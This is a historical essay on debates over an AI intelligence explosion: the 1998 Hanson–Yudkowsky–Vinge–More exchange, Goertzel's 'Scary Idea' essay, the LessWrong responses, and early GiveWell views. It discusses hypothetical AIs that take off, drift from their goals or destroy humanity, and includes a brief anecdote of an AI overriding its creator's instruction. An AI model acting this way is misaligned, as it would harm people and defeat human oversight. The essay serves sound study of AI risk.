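Hanson argued that the job gets harder, because a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and extra years of study eventually add less and less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a good deal over the century as people learned better ways to think and teach, but the rise had been steady rather than accelerating. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding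 up Moore's law, because chips also became harder to design.

The students and factory workers are the weaker examples, since neither can rebuild the brain that does the learning. The chip engineers come much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. They use existing chips to design new ones, so their product feeds back into their work, and the result was steady exponential growth.

Hanson later made the point more precise in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Re: AI big wins*. Suppose an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As it improves, it can carry out each idea faster, and perhaps judge it faster too, but it will already have used up the easy and promising ideas. If half of the ideas work at first and only one in ten works later, the AI must try ten ideas for each success instead of two. To keep up its old pace, it has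 to be five times faster, which would take seventeen successes. If the good ideas run out more quickly than that, progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting smarter.

Yudkowsky rejected this kind of evidence. When Hanson asked what he based his estimates on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence, Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He expected a seed AI to progress in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", as Hanson quotes him in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), because he saw the history of AI as a few big wins among many useless failures. In *[Fwd: AI big wins]* (1998), Yudkowsky added that programmers would build a series of AIs, each of which would either reach its full potential within hours or get stuck on something that would take it centuries.

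Hanson replied that if a handful of insights accounted for most of AI, Yudkowsky could write them down on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he argued, many small insights probably mattered too. Yudkowsky began his answer with a new paper that disputed whether evolution works mainly through tiny mutations, which was odd because he had just told Hanson that it was no time for reasoning by analogy. Another list member, John Clark, had a better answer. He asked what would happen if the rate of discovery rose astronomically, even if AI needed a billion small insights. Hanson said he would first need to hear why it should.

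### What explosive growth would take

Hanson also distinguished a bigger economy from a faster-growing one. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and better computers make every firm a fifth more productive overnight, output jumps by a fifth and then goes back to growing by 3 per cent a year. Smarter or faster minds would likewise cut the cost of some kinds of production once, and so raise output once. To raise the growth rate for good, they would have to keep improving at an increasing pace, which was the point in dispute. Hanson allowed that growth rates might rise with the size of the world economy, so that a one-time gain would also speed up growth a little. But this effect would have been at work for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect more than the acceleration already visible in history.

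Hanson had worked out the conditions for explosive growth a few months earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). In his model, an invention that makes some projects hugely profitable may do nothing for growth, because rivals use up the extra profit racing to be first. Growth explodes only if the invention greatly raises the return on the *worst* project that anyone still thinks worth funding. To do that, it must improve nearly every kind of capital at once, since whatever it fails to improve becomes a bottleneck. Even free electricity would hardly change the economy in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Computer prices were falling very fast, but it still took years to train people who understood both computers and the business that used them.

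With Hanson's standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, his equations reduce to

growth of the world economy = (*p* − *n*) × *σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*).

Here *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 per cent a year, and *n* is population growth, then about 1.4 per cent. The savings ratio *σ* is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's return that the investor gets to keep. The paper prints the formula as growth per person, but its figures fit only total growth. In 1995 *σ* was about 0.68, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent. If *p* and *n* stay the same, a *σ* of 0.9 gives about 14 per cent, and 0.99 gives about 158 per cent. Hanson estimated that *σ* had risen from 0.13 in 1750 and, if the trend continued, would get close to 1 around 2150.

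So his own model allowed for a singularity of sorts, in about a century and a half, through the combined effect of all new technologies. The date deserves little confidence because it rests on four data points, the earliest of which he called very crude. The model also bases its assumption about saving on investor preferences shaped by human evolution, and investors in an economy run by machines might have very different preferences.

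### More's two doubts

Max More had no doubt that somebody would eventually build an AI as intelligent as a person. According to Vinge, most people found that step the hardest to believe and the later ones easier. But More doubted the later steps, both that superintelligence would follow "quickly and almost automatically" and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

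More argued that speed alone would not produce a superintelligence. Vinge had remarked that a dog's mind, however fast, could not play chess. More thought that a human-level mind running at great speed would likewise still have a limited imagination and lose its way in long chains of reasoning. It would also have to wait for the results of its experiments. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make anybody much smarter, and More saw no reason why AIs should do better. One AI might think faster than one person, but many people can divide a research problem among themselves.

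More's argument from cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they cannot copy a brain, edit it and run it again the same day, as a seed AI could with its own program. But More granted that a superintelligence would find the next step easier than we find ours. He doubted only that enormous improvements would come within hours or weeks, and thought they might take years, decades or even centuries.

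Yudkowsky took up this first doubt on the second day, in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (1998). He asked readers to hold the AI's computing power fixed and consider its efficiency, meaning how intelligent it can be with a given amount of power. A smarter AI can optimise its own code better, and the more efficient code makes it smarter again. His hypothesis, as Hanson quotes it, was that there is a "Transcend Point" at which each gain in intelligence makes the code efficient enough to set off a further gain. This is the same kind of threshold as *k* = 1 in his later comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. The hypothesis describes what a runaway improvement would look like, but doesn't establish whether a real program would reach the threshold or how long it would stay above it.

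Max More thought a sudden change in the world even less likely than a sudden superintelligence. To change the world, a machine would need money and the help of people, companies and other machines, most of which would go on working at their usual pace. Physical changes would also take time unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. He thought that a few superintelligences would hardly affect the overall pace, while a great many would speed it up impressively, but over years. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and he still held this view in a later conversation with Ray Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*.

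The example of business computers shows how slowly people adopt a tool, so it bears on superintelligence only if the superintelligence has to work through people. Vinge thought it would not have to for long. In his answer to the novelist Gregory Benford, who had made a similar point, he found it plausible that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on anyone who stayed behind. Nobody in the debate had evidence about how soon this would happen. Vinge told More that he still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states spying on each other and taking bigger and bigger risks in the final hours.

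### The doubling argument

Hanson looked for a coherent argument for explosive growth, and the closest thing he could find was a passage from Yudkowsky's web page "Staring into the Singularity", which he quoted to the list on 18 September. Yudkowsky had announced the page to the list in November 1996 as being of interest "to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)".

Yudkowsky wrote that computing speed doubles about every two years because human researchers find ways to make computers faster. At that rate, computers would match human brains in about 2035. If the researchers were themselves computers, they would take two years to double the speed of computers, then move to the new machines and think twice as fast. The next doubling would still take two years of thinking, but only one calendar year. The one after that would take six months.

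| Doubling | Researchers' speed | Time taken | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × human | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 × human | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 4 × human | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 4 | 8 × human | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 5 | 16 × human | 6 weeks | about 3 years 10 months |

The total never passes four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. After *t* years the machines run at 4 ÷ (4 − *t*) times their original speed, which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 4. After ten doublings they are 1,024 times as fast, about a day and a half before the four years end. With human researchers, computers would be only four times as fast after four years.

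The arithmetic is right, so any fault must be in the assumptions. The passage assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking, and that thinking is all a doubling needs. If each new chip also takes three months in a factory, no doubling can take less than three months, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth, though much faster than before. Nothing in physics permits infinite speed, and Vinge said he had never meant "singularity" to imply that anything becomes infinite.

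Hanson disputed the link between the amount of thinking and the speed of progress. If all human thinking counts, computer doubling times should have shortened as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a drop to match. For most of history, the population grew with no progress in computer hardware at all. If only the thinking of people who work on computer hardware counts, he thought their numbers had risen over the last half century without a proportional change in doubling times, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that putting crowds of people to work on computers in 1700 would have helped much, or that hiring twice as many hardware researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

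These objections seriously weaken Yudkowsky's argument but don't quite address it, because Hanson was counting researchers, while Yudkowsky's machines are the same researchers thinking faster. When a staff doubles, people get in each other's way and repeat each other's work, and they can't divide up a line of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Researchers who think twice as fast have none of these problems, so they might get closer to halving the doubling time than a doubled staff would, at least until they had to wait for a factory.

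Yudkowsky did not defend the numbers. He told Finney and colleagues the same day that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it did not describe a plausible future, because it assumed without justification that the doublings would go on forever and left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence as opposed to speed. He called it a "least-case argument". He said that anyone who accepts that the world will be unrecognisable in a billion years already believes in a kind of Singularity, and merely assumes that it will arrive at a comfortable speed. But he argued that progress would no longer happen at the *human* rate once technology could improve the minds that make technology.

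Part of this survives Hanson's objections. If machines do the research, the historical pace of human research is a poor guide to theirs. But Yudkowsky was still using the scenario as a minimum that reality would probably exceed, and, as Hanson told him, a minimum needs defending like any other claim. Hanson also asked whether anybody apart from Yudkowsky considered his main post on the subject a persuasive technical analysis of timing rather than "suggestive prose".

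Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, pointed out that engineers were hardly "unenhanced minds" even in 1998. They used one chip to design a faster one, which helped them to design a faster one still, and they probably couldn't have built current chips without the earlier ones. So the loop that was supposed to explode was already running. The next step was obvious to him as well, and he asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why." (Ten years later, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* gave a reason why the loop had been so tame: computing power was not what held back Intel's engineers.)

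### What Vinge and Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky was much more specific about his own plans. He thought that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI of transhuman scientific ability running within five years. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, say a large part of the 1998 Internet, he would probably need ten years. He wrote that "We passed the point of no return in 1996," in the sense that no other field needed to make any progress.

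He explained that he believed in the Singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it", though he added that others might do it too. His forecast assumed a Manhattan Project that he never got, so nobody tested it as stated. It rested entirely on one young man's confidence in a design he had not built, and the part about the hour or the year rested, by his own account, on an amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology. He trusted Drexler about the fast hardware and imagined reassuring Drexler in return about the software, with each vouching for the part the other could not judge.

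Vinge was less sure of himself. On 15 September he listed the outcomes from most to least likely, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

1. a very hard takeoff, in finely distributed computer systems;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a very gentle merging of people and machines into one global organism.

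Vinge, who had made the Singularity famous, thus ranked its failure second, ahead of all the gradual routes. He suggested a mechanism for this failure, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He supposed that the best software anyone can build improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount to what the software can do, so exponential progress in chips would bring only linear progress in software. Big projects would keep collapsing under their own complexity. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of the "effectiveness" of software.

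If programmers kept engineering systems in the usual deterministic way, he said, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for the largest systems, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in the terms we use for animals. Neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line, took over much of AI in the 2010s, so this has held up rather well. He named two other signs to watch for: research groups that no longer run short of scientists and engineers, and lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries.

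Vinge and Yudkowsky both expected either a very hard takeoff, with an AI racing ahead within hours, or no takeoff at all, with AI stuck for centuries. Hanson and More thought a middle course most likely, in which progress speeds up but keeps meeting resistance. This difference matters more than the dates, because someone who expects an extreme will take decades of slow progress as a sign that the breakthrough has not happened yet, while someone who expects the middle will take them as evidence of how AI progresses.

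### Why the debate lost its focus

Hanson had chosen Vinge's version of the Singularity so that everyone would argue about the same thing. But by 11 September he was complaining that although many people expected some big, fast change, few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and most preferred to discuss their own version. Participants also discussed whether people could understand superhuman minds at all. Finney argued that people might be able to predict a few simple things about their successors, just as a butterfly that knows nothing of human society still does well to avoid large animals.

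Vinge then reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than those of the past. Neither claim was about how fast things would happen after that. Hanson conceded, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept backed by analysis, but Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them.

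This is a little hard on Vinge, who had given a reason for expecting speed, though only an analogy. But Yudkowsky, on the other side of the debate, had already reached a similar verdict. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, and that until somebody turned it into a specific model with assumptions others could challenge, people were only "battling analogies". He wanted them to debate the behaviour of a particular AI design, his own, which existed only on paper.

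Hanson wanted an argument that an economist could check. In a second post, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he asked what it could mean for a machine to have some multiple of human power, when machines were already that many times faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can earn, and the speed of change by economic growth. Yudkowsky had written that he did not "know or care about" rapid economic growth, because he was predicting particular events, such as the creation of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that he would accept other measures if Yudkowsky proposed some, but that "short time" and "rapidly" were not precise enough.

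He also asked why he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth when so many people believed in it. Yudkowsky had objected to being cast as a lone defender and named Moravec and Drexler as allies, though neither had accepted Hanson's invitation to comment. Another list member, quoted in a reply to Hanson, doubted that more than half a dozen people in the world met Yudkowsky's standard for an expert. The Australian transhumanist Mitchell Porter said he knew what would happen at the Singularity because he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing on 1 October, well after the debate's official end. Hanson called the argument from feedback "muddled", and Yudkowsky, with a sigh, explained it "one more time".

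By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky had withdrawn the doubling argument as a forecast, and nobody else on the list had produced a better calculation for a takeoff within hours or weeks. It had also become clear that the critics' objections were narrower than many people had thought. Max More expected superintelligence, and Hanson wrote in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998) that he had never said the Singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not explained what it was or given a coherent argument for it.

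Hanson even offered believers in a sudden Singularity a better argument than their own. The world economy's doubling time had shortened in a few fairly distinct steps over history, and another such step might cut it to about two years within decades. Hanson gave this "substantial credence". His rough explanation was that growth was limited by how fast the supply of workers could grow, and that AIs, or human minds copied into computers, would remove that limit. In a later article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected machine intelligence to bring a bigger break than the farming and industrial revolutions had. By 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued again, they agreed that AI could transform the economy very quickly and now disagreed about whether a single project could do it alone.

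## Critics close to the Institute: Ben Goertzel and XiXiDu

Unlike Hanson and More, Ben Goertzel was trying to build superintelligence, and for a while the Institute helped pay for the work. He chaired the AI company Novamente and had founded a series of conferences on AGI. In 2008 Novamente and the Institute provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's software, and Goertzel became the Institute's Director of Research. By his own account, OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as head of the Institute, it decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its aims. Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

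OpenCog combined several AI methods, including a probabilistic reasoning engine and a component that learned small programs. Goertzel expected the finished system to have the mind of a gifted but very odd child, which people would have to teach much as parents do. When he wrote about his work on his blog in 2010, many admirers of the Institute commented. Several hoped that OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody, and one told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

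### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel answered in October 2010 with an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). As he worded it, the idea is that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and thought that nanotechnology and biotechnology could too, but he objected to "highly likely". He added that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil did not accept the idea either, though a LessWrong reader asked where Bostrom had said so.

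He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would probably soon turn into something with little or no respect for them.
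3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Premise 4 contains most of the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons for believing it, and premise 3 adds the assumption of a takeoff. Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them.

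Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. Still, he thought enough intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe that discourages a mind from squashing others, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. Yudkowsky had believed something similar in the 1990s and given it up, and Goertzel offered no new reason for it. Goertzel also denied that human values are fragile. He considered them fairly robust because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms and will keep changing with technology. But those changes happened among people, who have much the same kind of brain, which an AGI might not have.

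Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not put odds on it. He considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff was to turn out well if the AGI seemed friendly but wasn't provably so. He thought people would learn what the outcome depended on by experimenting with early systems. His uncertainty is a good answer to someone who claims to know that AGI will kill everyone, but it is less reassuring as a reason to build one, since he couldn't say the odds of disaster were low without being able to estimate them.

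Goertzel wanted to build AGI because he thought doing without it was dangerous too. He doubted that unaided human minds could handle the technologies they were already creating, and he expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly lengthen life. He was much more worried about nasty people misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. His proposed slogan was "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!"

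### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel doubted that a provably safe AGI was even possible. A proof about a program applies to a real machine only if our physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Aliens might be waiting to eat us as soon as we reach an IQ of 333, and no proof can rule that out. A proof would also need a precise goal, and nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "safety" into one. Finally, he suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His own design on paper, GOLEM, might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. (He nevertheless thought it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.)

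The objection about aliens is too broad, since it would equally undermine the safety case for a bridge. The difficulty of stating the goal is far more serious, and Yudkowsky himself insisted that human value is complex. But it doesn't count against the Scary Idea, because if nobody can prove an AGI safe, then every AGI that anyone could build is the kind the idea describes as deadly.

Goertzel proposed that researchers build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. Engineers learn to make most things safe in roughly this way, and it works as long as the early systems do not take off while people are studying them. His dispute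 with the Institute therefore depended heavily on premise 3. Experimenting is the obvious way to learn if an artificial toddler can't start a hard takeoff, but if it can, there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

### The LessWrong replies

One LessWrong reader complained that Goertzel had misstated the point about fragile values. The main worry was that programmers would underestimate how complicated human values are and give an AGI crude substitutes, rather than that an AGI with roughly human values would drift away from them. The reader noted that Goertzel called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" as an objection to the Institute, when the Institute gave much the same reason for being careful. The correction is fair, and it strengthens the argument, because an AGI with the wrong values from the start is dangerous even if properly installed values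 are as robust as Goertzel thought.

Another reader argued that ordinary software, even an accounting program, nearly always has bugs in situations nobody has tested, but a self-improving AGI would have to be free of fatal bugs the first time it ran. When somebody asked whether the machine could fix its own bugs, the reader replied that it would first have to agree with its makers about what a bug is. The reader recalled a story in which the creator of an intelligent spaceship said the goal was to reach the stars but set a course for a planet. The ship took the planetary course for a mistake and corrected it.

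Goertzel's plan to teach an AGI good values also drew the objection that what a mind can learn depends on what kind of mind it is. For example, a hungry tiger can still bite off the arm of someone who has cared for it for years. A more conciliatory reader thought a full proof of Friendliness was out of reach and would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself. But this reader also saw a lot of room between waiting for a proof and publishing everything without precautions, which they described as normal practice in AI research.

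The readers disagreed about whether the Institute had ever written down its argument. One was shocked that Goertzel said it hadn't, believing he must have read the relevant posts. Another said his reconstruction matched what they had been reading on LessWrong, and found it odd that he claimed to have had to construct it. A third said the Institute could settle the matter by linking to a well-organised argument, and that if none existed, writing one should be a high priority.

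### The 2012 dialogue

Seventeen months later there was still no such link. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, spent January disagreeing about how to reason and reached the Scary Idea only in March. Muehlhauser wanted an AI, and people, to approximate the laws of probability as closely as they could. Goertzel replied that the mathematical case for those laws assumes unlimited computing power, and that nobody had shown which method is best for a mind with very little of it. He also suspected that extrasensory perception was real, which hurt his reputation on LessWrong.

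They then considered a superintelligence whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser saw no reason for such a machine to change its goal, since by its own standards the goal would be fine. Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. Pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computing, so he thought any real intelligence would run partly on processes not aimed at its stated goals, and that these could make its goals drift. He believed that an intelligent system free to revise its goals as it interacted with the world would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite. Even if Goertzel was right, the goals such a system ended up with might not include caring about people.

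Goertzel had improved his answer to the claim about random minds. In 2010 Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class he taught with his father at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was "almost sure" to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds has practically no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, and to raise it carefully among people. By his account, Salamon then fell back on the claim that there was at least *some* risk, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry.

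His reply refutes the argument as he reports it, because engineers don't choose designs at random, but not the one his LessWrong readers had given, in which the programmers try to give the AI human values and fail.

Goertzel said he'd had much the same exchange with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson and others over the years. It annoyed him that people from the Institute would announce that his work was almost certain to kill everyone and then, when challenged, defend only the claim that the risk wasn't zero. He asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a common intuition with no such argument behind it.

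Muehlhauser, the executive director of the then twelve-year-old Institute, agreed that it owed people clear arguments. He promised to write some for whatever he still believed after working through them. He acknowledged that the Scary Idea was commonly held at the Institute, although nobody had published "a clear, formal argument" for it to his satisfaction. He wished that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had, ten years earlier, written something like the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the Singularity.

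Muehlhauser and Goertzel also agreed that Muehlhauser's paper with Salamon did not fill the gap. Goertzel found little in the paper to dispute. He considered its warning about what an uncontrolled explosion *could* do almost obvious and called the whole position "plain vanilla Singularitarianism".

One reader of the dialogue found it strange that anyone thought the argument was missing and supplied it in a few lines. A hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful very quickly. During the takeoff, the AI comes to understand its own design, and its goals become permanently fixed. Unless those goals include everything that matters to people, the results will be horrible, and an AI is unlikely to arrive at human values by itself. The argument is clear, but it assumes a hard takeoff, which Goertzel disputed.

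Another reader thought that the two sides were picturing different machines. People on LessWrong imagined an AI as a program that pursues its goal in a completely literal way, while Goertzel imagined something at least partly like a person. In this reader's view, people on LessWrong tended to assume, without arguing for it, that an AI would not be person-like enough, so Goertzel had some reason to be sceptical. This difference helps explain why he could find the Institute's conclusion baffling while its supporters found it obvious.

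### XiXiDu's question

Unlike Goertzel, most people whom the Institute (SIAI) asked for money could not judge an AI design for themselves. In August 2010 one of them, a German LessWrong user and SIAI donor who called himself XiXiDu, asked what he was supposed to do about it. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (XiXiDu, 2010), he said that he could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether it rested on anything, since a set of ideas can be consistent and still be fiction. He saw estimates based on other estimates, without data or peer review, and called it "a castle in the air". He considered superhuman AI too speculative to support a whole movement and a long series of further inferences, though he did not say it was impossible.

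XiXiDu also wondered why, if the danger was so great, Vinge, Hanson and Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn people, and why Drexler and Minsky had not signalled their support. For someone who can't check an argument, it is reasonable to look at what informed people do about it. He later tried this on the mathematician John Baez, who had interviewed Yudkowsky and said he had read most of the material. XiXiDu concluded that either there was no strong case or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it. (Baez might also have understood it and given it less weight.)

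The worry about inferences built on inferences is that their uncertainties compound. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the conclusion is only about 35 per cent likely (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he was so sure of every step that the conclusion was still close to certain. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell later made a related objection to relying on very specific scenarios.

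Yudkowsky replied that XiXiDu had misunderstood the structure of the argument. He regarded a rapid intelligence explosion as the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning separate routes, only one of which has to work. If three independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and every extra route raises it. He also said that the main claims were simple and that the long arguments existed mostly to defeat objections. He argued, for example, that most possible artificial minds would not think at human speed, so we should expect either slow minds, which don't matter, or fast ones.

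The example about speed is a good one, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if machines thought exactly as fast as people. But Yudkowsky supported the claim that AI would be unfriendly in the same way, by counting possible minds, and Goertzel's reply to Salamon applies to that argument. (Yudkowsky's better argument was that most intuitive ways of building a friendly mind also fail.) Having several routes to a takeoff also makes only the takeoff more likely. A donor had to believe that AI would take off, that it would be hostile by default, and that this particular Institute could do something about it, and the chances of these three still have to be multiplied together.

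Yudkowsky said that XiXiDu should choose where to donate by multiplying the good each charity might do by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the charity with the highest result. He added that XiXiDu should account for any difficulty in judging the claims when estimating the probability, but could not suspend judgement. XiXiDu asked to see the formulas, the variables and a worked example from someone at the Institute. Yudkowsky gave no figures in his reply and told him several times to read the debate with Hanson, which had left Hanson unconvinced.

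Yudkowsky, who was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit, asked other readers to find the links he mentioned. XiXiDu answered that an organisation that asks for money to save the world should not leave its reasoning scattered through thousands of posts and comments. One of the Institute's donors told him that he just wanted a brochure. XiXiDu probably did want one, and it was a modest request.

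This donor had given more reasons than anyone else for supporting the Institute, and they were surprisingly modest. He said he was only upper middle class but had covered more than 3 per cent of its running costs that year. He thought the Institute would very likely fail in every way, but he supported it because he had found nobody better working on the problem.

Other readers did offer evidence. One cited the chess program Rybka, which was rated 3265. That was further above Garry Kasparov's best rating of 2851 than Kasparov's was above a new grandmaster's. Another described engineers who set a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, to optimise itself. The first pass made it faster, so it could do slightly more optimisation on the second, but the gains did not keep building on each other. A non-expert can check both examples, but they involve narrow programs and so don't establish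 what a general one would do.

Some readers thought XiXiDu didn't understand the Institute's claims. A critic on LessWrong warned of groupthink and took Yudkowsky's reply as a sign that the Institute's staff dismissed objections whenever they doubted the person making them. Three readers' votes had been enough to hide another of this critic's comments.

### Muehlhauser's list of criticisms

Muehlhauser, who posted on LessWrong as lukeprog (2011), tried to gather the opposing arguments in one place. He published *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* on 22 November 2011, about two months after the Institute hired him. The piece gave each criticism a heading, a quotation from someone who had made it, and a response.

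Many of the quotations came from a collection of short statements by well-known technologists, and some were very weak. T. J. Rodgers, a chip-company founder, compared the Singularity to extraterrestrial life and said that if it were there, we would have seen it by now. Muehlhauser's entire response was "Not true." Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, thought machines would lack the human ability to manipulate things with fingers. Muehlhauser answered that robotics was making strong progress.

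The brain theorist Jeff Hawkins had made a better objection, that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time. Muehlhauser replied that a superintelligent machine spread across the Internet could learn from billions of copies of itself at once. But this reply assumes that the machine is already superintelligent, and Hawkins was asking how a machine could become superintelligent so quickly.

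Several commenters criticised the page by lukeprog (Muehlhauser). One called it "the kid version" and asked where the good opposing arguments were. Another said it read like "singularity apologetics", and Stuart Armstrong suggested renaming it "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". Giles said that answering every objection on the same page made it look as if Muehlhauser would not list one until he had a reply. Giles would have tried to write the most convincing attack possible, including answers to the obvious defences, and left the responses for another page. Giles's comment scored 16 points, nearly as many as the page's 19.

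The readers also raised better objections than most of those on the page. One argued that a prediction covering 150 years with no milestones is a wild guess, and recalled a 1966 radio programme that had promised control of the weather by 2000. Another asked whether each new level of intelligence might be harder to reach than the last. A third mocked the usual picture of self-improvement, in which the AI sits at a desk like a film hacker, finds the line of code that sets the size of its working memory and doubles it. A real mind, human or artificial, may have no such line.

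Muehlhauser accepted some of this criticism. When a reader complained of "too much theory, not enough empirical evidence", he added the complaint to the page and conceded that even work already in progress would not supply enough evidence. XiXiDu claimed that his own criticisms were better than the technologists', and Muehlhauser agreed that this was true of the page as it stood. In one of the posts XiXiDu had in mind, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a cornucopia that can produce any amount of novelty, without asking where the novelty comes from.

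LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion* later collected links to Muehlhauser's list, Goertzel's essay and several other attacks on what it described as the prevailing view on the site. So the community was open about its critics and often upvoted them, but open disagreement from a member could still surprise people. A reader of *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* congratulated its author on being, as far as the reader could tell, "the first in our tribe to dissent".

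## GiveWell's 2012 assessment and the Institute's replies

XiXiDu had asked the Institute for evidence as a single donor wondering where to give. The next person to ask was Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors for a living. He had worked at a hedge fund before he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show they did a lot of good. GiveWell concentrated on areas such as international aid, so it could reasonably have ignored a nonprofit preparing for superintelligence. But some of its followers admired the Institute and kept asking about it, and in September 2011 GiveWell announced a new branch, GiveWell Labs, that would consider any cause.

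### What Karnofsky had said before the essay

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he said that most arguments for charities of this kind sounded as if they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. Another commenter asked what would happen if a charity tried to reduce the risk of extinction and increased it instead, a possibility that became one of Karnofsky's main criticisms in 2012.

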